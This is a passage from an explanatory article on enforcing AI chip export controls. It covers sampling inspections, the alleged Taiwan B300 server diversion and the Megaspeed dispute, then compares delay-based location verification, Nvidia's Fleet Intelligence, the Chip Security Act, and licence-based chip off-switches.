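Chips also tend to go missing in groups. Suppose the record lists the 10,000 chips as spread evenly over 20 sites, but one site is empty and accounts for all 500 missing chips. An inspector who limits travel by visiting three sites and checking 20 chips at each makes 60 checks, but has only a 15 percent chance of choosing the empty site. Sampling 60 chips across the whole record restores the 95 percent chance of finding a missing chip, but requires visiting nearly every site. For remote sites, an inspector might first ask for signed answers over the network and travel only where something looks wrong, though a relay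 could defeat the remote check.

Innocent gaps in the record also cause problems. If 1 percent of chips are away for repair and nobody has recorded it, 59 checks will include at least one of them about 45 percent of the time, and inspectors will get used to hearing that missing chips are out for repair. A clean result also holds only for the day of the visit; the Malaysian shell company shipped out its chips afterwards. Inspectors therefore need to make return visits unpredictable. If one owner has several sites, they need to check them on the same day or by device identity, so that the owner can't show the same chips twice.

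### The forged record in Taiwan

Nvidia and Super Micro already had controls of this kind for servers with the B300, a restricted Blackwell chip. Buyers had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, document the end user and promise not to resell. If an order was for more than eight servers, staff from both companies had to inspect the site. On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in a case where these controls allegedly failed at nearly every step.

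According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a server seller called Flying Tiger got onto the whitelist by means that prosecutors have not disclosed. It ordered 130 servers, supposedly for space rented from the data-centre company Chief Telecom, which had too little electricity and bandwidth for them. (At roughly 14 kilowatts each, 130 servers need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling.) An Nvidia distribution manager named Chang allegedly knew about the shortfall, but told Nvidia that the required verification was complete and asked it to approve the order.

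One of the data centre's project managers is among the accused, so asking the data centre would not have helped. The accused also include two Super Micro sales managers, the head of the distributor that placed the order and the head of a customs-clearance firm. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* cites the trade paper Digitimes's judgement that the system was "defeated from the inside". Prosecutors say some defendants also created fake websites.

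Seventy-four servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Taiwanese customs officials stopped the other 56 after noticing irregularities in a shipment declared for Japan, the Taipei Times (2026) reports. The border check therefore caught servers even though the companies' own paperwork had passed.

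Prosecutors want the maximum of five years in prison for four defendants, including Chang. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities, and Super Micro said the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation.

Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, notes that the case involves no hacking or counterfeit hardware. Device keys would have made no difference at the point of sale, because the servers were genuine. But the order went out in stages, and someone outside the sales chain could have stopped the later deliveries by demanding signed answers from Chief Telecom's halls after the first ones.

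### Did Nvidia account for Megaspeed's chips?

The alleged fault in Taiwan was a false record, whereas the Megaspeed dispute is over whether anyone had a complete one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said of Megaspeed, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". But Megaspeed's import records and Nvidia's count differ by about 50,000 GPUs. The data centres that Nvidia described to Washington also differ from Megaspeed's public account of its facilities, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*.

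Huang's claim and the import records could both be right. The claim is about deployments, and a GPU in a warehouse, or one that Megaspeed sold on, isn't deployed. Import totals can also be too high, for example if a server crosses a border twice between subsidiaries. If there is an innocent explanation, a list of each GPU's identifier and location would do much to confirm it. Megaspeed said on November 12, 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory, but it did not disclose how many GPUs it owns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

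Huang had also said that Nvidia "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion". Nobody can estimate the probability of diversion from that statement without knowing the sample size, the list Nvidia sampled from and the test it used. If Nvidia sampled from chips that customers showed it, it would almost certainly have found no diversion.

Huang was much more cautious when two congressional committees questioned him on December 1. He could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). That is a press release from the committee's Republican majority, which is openly critical of Huang, and Congress had not released the transcript when CBS News published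 *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. In prepared testimony, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Because this claim is about what Nvidia believed, it could be true even if 50,000 GPUs were found in Shanghai. Dan Traficonte, a specialist in US–China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that Nvidia could have done everything in its power and Megaspeed could still have got around it.

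At a Senate hearing two days later, Huang also faced questions about an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Even without such a relationship, a maker has a financial interest in its largest customers, so someone else should check its count.

The investigations into Megaspeed are unfinished. The US Justice Department leads a criminal inquiry and had disclosed no charges by mid-November, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. On November 23 the US government put the company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Reuters has since found contracts and other documents covering $13.3 billion of Nvidia technology, but Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* (2026) stresses that these documents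 don't prove that anyone shipped the equipment illegally to China or that Chinese firms used it remotely.

Malaysia is examining whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported its servers, and its prime minister says there is no evidence that any left the country. In Indonesia, police searched a Megaspeed site at the FBI's request and found unused racks but no GPUs. The Straits Times bases its account of the search, and of a suspicion that the chips were then flown to China by private jet, on a single anonymous official. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) cites shipping records showing that the Indonesian subsidiary imported H100s and related parts between 2024 and 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

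### Inspectors and informants

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, moved slowly in this case. It opened the investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police that June. The blacklisting came 17 months after the visit, although Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in the meantime.

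BIS has few people to inspect sites. In 2025 it had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, who would reach about 100 sites a year at two visits a week, and chips are only one of many controlled goods. Prosecutions have still increased. The two departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

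Informants could make up for some of the missing inspectors. A scheme like the one alleged in Taiwan needs many people to keep quiet, and any of them could report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay someone whose original information leads to a fine 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects, so a $100 million fine would bring $10 million to $30 million. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the informant every 30 days (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The bill would also protect informants against retaliation and give BIS 120 days from enactment to set up a secure reporting site (Mangalorean, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

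The reward depends on someone paying a fine, so an employee of Nvidia or Super Micro could expect a payout, but a clerk at a Malaysian shell company with an empty bank account could not. The bill appropriates no new funds. Fines would pay for both the rewards and the running of the programme, so BIS's existing staff might have to handle the first wave of tips, each with a 60-day deadline.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 and sent it to the House. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Informants can already report violations in other ways, including through a Justice Department pilot programme on corporate crime that covers export violations, according to the National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*.

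## Verifying where a chip is

A custody record lists where each chip should be, but BIS has too few inspectors to visit many sites, so several proposals would check a chip's location over the internet. GPS is poorly suited to this because its signals often can't get through data centre walls and a cheat can fake them with about $200 of equipment, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. The paper recommends timing the chip's reply to a message instead. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply must come from nearby.

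### How a delay limits the distance

The method needs a server at a known place, called a landmark, and a chip with a device key.

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends back the signature. Most GPUs can't use the network themselves, so the server's main processor passes the messages along.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives, and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
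4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most about 100 km:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms

Suppose a chip's record places it near Singapore, and a landmark there receives a signed answer from the chip in 3 ms. The chip must be within 300 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so an answer from there would take at least 26 ms by fibre. Even a radio or laser link through empty space, at 300,000 km per second, would take 17 ms.

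A 300 km circle around Singapore includes Johor and part of Sumatra, so the 3 ms answer rules out China, but the chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Any answer by fibre in under 20 ms would be enough to rule out China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore.

| Fastest answer to the Singapore landmark | Farthest the chip can be | What follows |
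|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | Not in China |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | Not in China |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | Shenzhen is just possible, and so is a slow route from Singapore |
| 60 ms | 6,000 km | Could be almost anywhere in Asia |
| None | No limit | Switched off, disconnected, in transit or diverted |

The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 30 ms, the formula gives a limit of more than 3,000 km even for a chip next door to the landmark. The verifier can subtract the signing time, but should subtract only the shortest time in which that model of chip can sign. Otherwise, a host who found a way to speed up signing could keep the chip outside the calculated limit, by up to 100 km for each excess millisecond subtracted.

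Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a protocol in 1993 that avoids most of this problem. The device commits to a string of secret random bits, uses them to answer a rapid series of one-bit challenges, and signs the whole exchange after the timing ends. On a GPU, the component that holds the secret bits would have to answer the challenges itself.

### Why a host can't remove the delay

A host can easily slow a chip's answers, for example by holding each message for 50 ms, but this only widens the circle of possible locations and draws attention to the chip. A smuggler needs faster answers, and a machine in Singapore can't supply them for a chip in Shenzhen because it lacks the chip's device key and can't replay old signatures. Forwarding the number to Shenzhen takes 26 ms on its own. Timing can therefore expose a relay that would fool an inspector who only collected signatures over the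 network.

A single fast answer shows that the chip was nearby at that moment, but slow answers don't show that it was far away, no matter how many there are. The method can therefore show that a chip is outside China much more easily than it can prove that a chip is there. Proof would require a fast answer to a landmark in a place such as Hong Kong, and a smuggler has a strong incentive to avoid giving one.

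IAPS warns that a host could make a chip appear closer by renting "dark fibre", which is spare cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* states that a host can't reduce the delay below the true travel time. Both are right, because the answer depends on how the verifier converts time into distance. Ordinary internet traffic covers much less than 100 km per millisecond of round trip, the limit set by the speed of light in fibre, so some schemes measure typical speeds between landmarks and draw smaller circles to match. A private line can exceed those typical speeds and make the chip appear closer than it is, but this doesn't work if the verifier calculates distance using the speed of light in fibre.

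IAPS gives the example of a chip sold to a company in Tokyo, where the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Measured internet round trips to Osaka take about 9.3 ms from Tokyo and 48.5 ms from Shanghai. Shanghai is roughly 1,370 km from Osaka, so even a perfectly straight fibre could not cut its round trip below 13.7 ms. If the verifier accepts only answers under 12 ms, an honest chip in Tokyo passes and a chip in Shanghai fails over any fibre. However, a radio or laser link could cut the Shanghai round trip to about 9.1 ms. To exclude that too, the verifier would have to base the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum, and the Tokyo chip, at 9.3 ms, would narrowly fail. IAPS found in informal experiments that this stricter rule might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time. Putting a landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem.

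Better measurement helps little near a border. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, a difference of 1 ms in signal delay. IAPS estimates that a dark-fibre line between them would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which anyone running a large cluster could afford.

A smuggler could also try to extract the device key and leave it in a cheap computer in Singapore, which could sign within 3 ms while the chip works in Shenzhen. To prevent this, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising each GPU by its physical quirks instead of a key. A program makes different parts of the GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed depends on tiny manufacturing differences. A new starting number changes the result, so the host can't reuse an old one.

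Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200s, with two starting numbers and ten runs for each. They registered eight of the ten runs and tried to match the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. The method looks useful for identifying a chip, but each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is still far too slow for locating one by timing its replies. If the run time varies by even 1 percent, the uncertainty is 29 ms, more than the whole round trip to Shenzhen. A host might also speed up the program by overclocking the GPU.

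### Detours and extra landmarks

Even a chip at its declared location often appears farther away than it is, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS followed a message from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km apart, that travelled 11,050 km via Munich and Helsinki. In its data, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. A round trip of 356 ms allows a distance of up to 35,600 km, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

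Congestion and detours can only add time, so the verifier should repeat the measurement and keep the fastest result. An unsigned technical outline with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 measurements in a row. If the result still looks suspicious, the verifier should repeat the measurements over several hours or days before flagging the chip. The outline also recommends placing landmarks in data centres that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers, since some providers route domestic traffic through another country.

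With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. The smallest circle usually limits its location the most. If a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from Singapore, a 1 ms response to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur narrows its position far more than ten responses to landmarks in Singapore, Jakarta and Bangkok.

Extra landmarks also protect against one that gives false results. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated position by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a system designed to tolerate such landmarks. The system located internet hosts to within 100 km over much of the area tested.

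An attacker who controls only the chip's network connection can also shift the estimate, by delaying the answers to some landmarks more than others. In a 2010 experiment that IAPS cites, Phillipa Gill and colleagues moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km this way, with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. This attack threatens schemes that report a best guess, such as the middle of the overlap. If the verifier uses the speed of light to draw the circles, the true position stays inside the overlap, because added delay only makes the circles larger. A verifier who wants to know whether a chip could be in China should therefore check the whole overlap instead of the best guess.

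### Chips that don't answer

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the method reveals nothing about a chip during shipping and storage, because a boxed chip can't respond. Smugglers often divert chips at that stage. Some lawful data centres also keep their machines offline for security, and an ordinary firewall will block a landmark's messages unless the owner lets them through.

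A chip's failure to respond to a location check is useful evidence only if the verifier knows that the chip should be responding. With a custody record, the verifier can list the chips that have never responded since delivery and those that have recently stopped, and ask their owners why. The verifier must also decide how often a chip has to respond. A chip that responds only on the first of each month could spend most of the month elsewhere, though moving a rack of servers back and forth would be expensive.

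For chips that can't respond to a remote location check, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick a few serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that this would disrupt data centres very little, because operators already replace broken GPUs. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s found a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year.

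Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but the deadline seems too long. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler asked to present one chip could fetch it in time. Requests for 50 chips at once would be much harder to meet, particularly if the chips were in use. Embassy staff would also have to power up each chip and request a signature from it, because otherwise they might accept a replica with the right sticker.

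An auditor can also inspect a site over live video, telling the owner's staff where in the building to carry the camera, which racks to open and what code to hold up. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as only moderately effective, partly because AI can now generate convincing video in real time.

### Trials on real chips

The best published measurements come from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, which tested rented GPUs using RIPE Atlas, a public worldwide network of small measuring devices called probes. For a B200, 169 probes responded. The researchers discarded one because its registered position would have required a signal faster than light. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The nearest probe received a reply in 0.79 ms, which limits the distance to 79 km.

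| Machine tested | Landmarks that gave usable answers | Smallest circle | Result | Decoys ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 server | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| V100 server | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| GPU host in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Somewhere within a continent-sized area | 9 of 10 |

The V100, an older Nvidia chip, had almost as many landmarks as the B200 but a much weaker result, because the nearest was farther away. In the Sofia test, the circles were so large that Reykjavik passed as well as Sofia. (The researchers count 11 decoys in this test, but one of the 11 places they list is Sofia itself.)

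In all of these tests, the probes timed an ordinary network reply from the server, not a signed answer from a GPU. A separate program recorded the GPU's memory timing as a fingerprint to identify it. Because the timed reply doesn't contain the fingerprint, a machine at the claimed site could answer the probes and pass the fingerprinting job to a GPU elsewhere, although the researchers argue that the fingerprint prevents such a relay. The results show how well network timing can locate a cooperative server, but not that the full method would resist a smuggler.

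Trials with a device key have been run, but their results are much less informative. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary working version on H100s, but they don't give its accuracy. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that this version used ordinary servers rented from Google, so a verifier might not need to build its own landmarks. Nvidia had privately demonstrated its software by December 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

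Supporters of tracking often quote an accuracy of about 50 miles, or 80 km. That requires the chip to answer within about 0.8 ms, including any signing time that the verifier can't subtract. The B200 test achieved this accuracy with a probe close by, but a typical data centre in Southeast Asia may not have one. An accuracy of several hundred kilometres is a safer assumption, and is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen.

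### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's location software is part of Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. Fleet Intelligence is free and meant mainly to help operators keep their GPUs running. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent reports power use, temperature, workload, memory errors, network performance, and driver and firmware versions. It can read this data but can't change settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

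The data go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the operator can see all its GPUs on a dashboard and download reports. Nvidia therefore holds the data, but it doesn't automatically have the location of every customer's GPUs.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 but doesn't attest them. It relies on the agent's unsigned report, so an operator who altered the agent might be able to report GPUs that were no longer there. For the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service checks a signed answer every day.

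It is less clear how the service establishes location. Avellar and Grunewald describe a system that times messages between the chips and servers run by Nvidia. The announcement of the May 2026 release mentions only groups of machines that the customer enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. If those groups are the only source, the service relies on the customer to report the location accurately. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

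Until recently, operators could also decline to install the software, which is why Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling. On November 30, 2026, a day before Huang's interview with congressional committees, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will use it to show the Commerce Department which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

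Nvidia has not given a start date for the rule or disclosed any penalty for a company that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The rule also would not cover a shell company that claims to be buying servers for its own use.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. Enrolment is also voluntary, and smugglers are unlikely to enrol. It would be more useful to know what share of the GPUs sold to each country are enrolled, and how long after delivery their owners enrolled them.

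### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some of these checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a bipartisan House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed an amended version in March 2026.

That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The original bill allowed only 180 days. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been diverted, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House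 panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The Chip Security Act defines its requirement much more broadly than the location-tracking mandate that news reports often describe. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could require timed responses from every chip, or only a yearly visit and a list of serial numbers.

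Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so owners might have time to move chips before an inspection or bring them back for it. The Malaysian shell company described earlier benefited from an inspection it had time to prepare for. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations without a change to the bill.

The Senate added the Chip Security Act to its version of the annual defence bill in the summer of 2026, along with two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. On December 4, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that all three were set to be included in the final defence bill, after Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval they needed, agreed the day before. Her sources said the three bills had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the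 Act is likely to become law, but both chambers still have to vote on the final version and the president has to sign it. If that happens in December 2026 and the committee's deadline survives, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027.

### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia had acknowledged in May 2025 that it could develop a system to report location, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Foster also says that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Newsroom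 America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The technology can be feasible even though it is untested. Trade associations wanted a full technical review before any legislation, arguing in part that nobody had validated the method on a global scale. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's reply to the bill's critics, calls this a catch-22 because the same associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. That complaint is fair, but so is the associations' concern about false alarms. If one in 1,000 chips in permitted locations failed the test each week, a million such chips would produce 1,000 false alarms a week, far more than BIS's few inspectors could follow up. Nvidia could help settle the matter by publishing the failure rate for the 100,000 GPUs it already monitors.

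Some critics also call the requirements burdensome. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The range for landmarks matches an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. Its upper end is only about what 400 smuggled chips would sell for at $31,000 each. These estimates leave out the cost to data centres of opening their firewalls and to governments of investigating alarms, which could easily be larger. The bill's supporters point out that, for sites that stay off the internet, the bill also allows audits and certifications by American companies.

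The most heated objection is that tracking would create a backdoor, a hidden way into the chip. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or tracking hardware. Critics in the United States compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read private messages.

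With a timed signature, the landmark receives only a signature and a delay, which reveal nothing about the data or models on the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a version that reveals even less, in which the chip times the landmark's answers itself and reports only that it is in an allowed area. This would need a more secure chip than those now on sale, because the verifier would have to trust the chip's clock and calculation.

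The suspicion is still understandable. Several tracking proposals, including IAPS's and the unsigned outline, also call for chips that slow down or stop working in the wrong country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill forbids kill switches, but the sentence it quotes from the 2025 text only rules out reading the bill as requiring one, so a chipmaker could still build one voluntarily. Foreign customers would also have to trust that a firmware update from Nvidia did nothing except respond to landmarks. Publishing the code and letting outsiders confirm that it matches what runs on the chip would address these concerns better than a denial.

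The same group argues that the data would stay with companies, which would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Nvidia's November announcement goes further, since the neoclouds must be able to show their chips' locations in government audits.

Chipmakers also fear losing sales, because foreign governments that distrust tracked chips may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, even though Huawei's chips are worse. Supporters of tracking argue that it would increase sales, because Washington would let more chips go to countries like Malaysia if it could check that they stayed there. Neither side has good figures. China's government has repeatedly denounced the three bills as an attempt to turn trade and technology into weapons, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. But the Chinese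 market matters less to this argument than it used to, because Nvidia has told its investors to expect no revenue from it. The neoclouds that must now install Fleet Intelligence will be a better test. If they keep buying from Nvidia, the threat to sales was probably exaggerated, at least while buyers have no comparable chip to switch to.

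## Licensing chips so that they run only with permission

Inspections and location checks can reveal that a chip is missing, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. Offline licensing would make a chip stop, or slow down sharply, unless it regularly receives a new digital licence signed by an authority such as a regulator. The chip checks the licence itself without a live connection, so the owner of an offline machine could load the licence from a memory stick.

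The permission has to expire because owners control every message that reaches their chips and could block a command to switch them off. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls a time-limited licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

### What a licence contains and how the chip checks it

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number, an allowance in clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work) and the regulator's signature. The chip uses it as follows:

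1. The chip starts up and checks that its maker signed the firmware.
2. It looks for a licence in its memory.
3. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
4. It permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
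5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing.

Owners could load several licences in advance to avoid interruptions. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which an H100 running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under a week.

A chip could also slow down, rather than halt, when its license expires. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a scheme in which, according to Ansari, an unlicensed GPU falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. A smuggler with 1,000 such GPUs would have the computing power of ten licensed ones.

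### What the owner must not be able to change

The chip must check the firmware's signature at start-up (secure boot), or the owner could load firmware that ignores licences. Secure boot would still accept firmware from before the scheme, which carries the maker's genuine signature, so the chip also needs rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only go up. Petrie recommends that the regulator request a signed report from each chip showing that this number has risen. If a later version has a flaw, anyone who stays on that version can keep exploiting it.

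The record of used licences needs similar protection. If an owner could restore the memory holding it to an earlier state, they could reuse one licence forever. Fuses prevent this because they can't change back, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 fuses over five years would allow one licence every 18 days.

Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a fresh random number and accept only a licence signed for that number. The chip would then not have to keep a record of old licences, but it would need a new licence every time it started.

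Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie concludes that the H100 probably has the features this design needs, although it is unclear how much protected memory is free.

### Expiry by date or by work

A licence that expires on a set date is easy to understand, but the chip must keep track of the date. Its clock would have to keep running without mains power, and the owner must not be able to set it back. A metered licence doesn't depend on the date, so the chip needs only a counter that the owner can't reset.

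Petrie prefers to count clock cycles because every AI chip can do so and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been switched on. Chips often have several clocks, and comparing them could expose tampering. In the simplest version of the design, though, any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power, so a chip that restarted every day would lose most of a weekly licence.

Other meters measure the work more directly. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce RAND's list, which includes arithmetic operations, data moved to memory or between chips, and energy. A regulator would probably need more than one meter, because one on a chip's floating-point units, for example, would miss calculations that the owner moved to its integer units. The H100 already counts many of these quantities, but Ansari notes that its counters are accessible through firmware and that Nvidia designed them for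 debugging, not for use against a dishonest owner.

Consider a data centre with 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak 16-bit speed of an H100. If the owner expects to use 40 percent of that capacity for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 operations

or 3.1 × 10^21 per chip. A licence that simply lasted 90 days would allow up to 7.8 × 10^24 operations, two and a half times as many, because nothing would stop the owner from running the chips at full speed.

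| Each chip's licence expires after | If use rises from 40% to 60% | If the chip is off for 30 days | What needs protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 calendar days | No effect | The owner loses 30 days | The chip's clock |
| 1.3 × 10^16 clock cycles | No effect | Nothing lost if the chip can save its meter | The cycle counter |
| 3.1 × 10^21 operations | Runs out after 60 days | Nothing lost if the chip can save its meter | Counters on all the arithmetic units |

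The regulator should issue the 90-day budget in instalments, because a diverted chip could keep using a budget issued all at once. Suppose the regulator adds a 10 percent margin and divides the total into weekly licences of about 2.7 × 10^20 operations per chip. To get the next batch, the owner sends a signed report from every chip showing its meter reading and firmware version. The regulator confirms that the chips have used their earlier licences, since an owner could otherwise stockpile them, and checks the custody record and any recent inspection for signs that chips are missing. It then signs 1,000 new licences, one for each chip.

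If each chip may hold one spare licence, a chip that disappears has at most two weeks of work left at the planned rate, or about 1 percent of a four-year working life. Shorter licences would reduce this but would give honest owners less time to deal with a late renewal.

A budget for each chip does not limit the total computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The 1,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach that figure, but 3,200 chips with identical licences could reach it in 90. To enforce such a threshold, a regulator would also have to know which chips were used to train the same model.

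### Designs that need new hardware

A firmware scheme depends on a few components that a skilled attacker could target, so several researchers have proposed building licensing into new chips. The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), began with the *flex HEGs memo* (2024). The memo requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently destroying the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

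The 2025 version puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a second processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys and can blow fuses to disable the chip. The guarantee processor can require a licence for all use or only for certain jobs, such as very large training runs. It can also add up the operations that different chips contributed to one model, which a meter on a single chip can't do.

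All of a chip's traffic would pass through this processor, and Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much that would slow the chip. The processor would also be a single point of attack. To avoid this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data, and stops it when the block's allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100.

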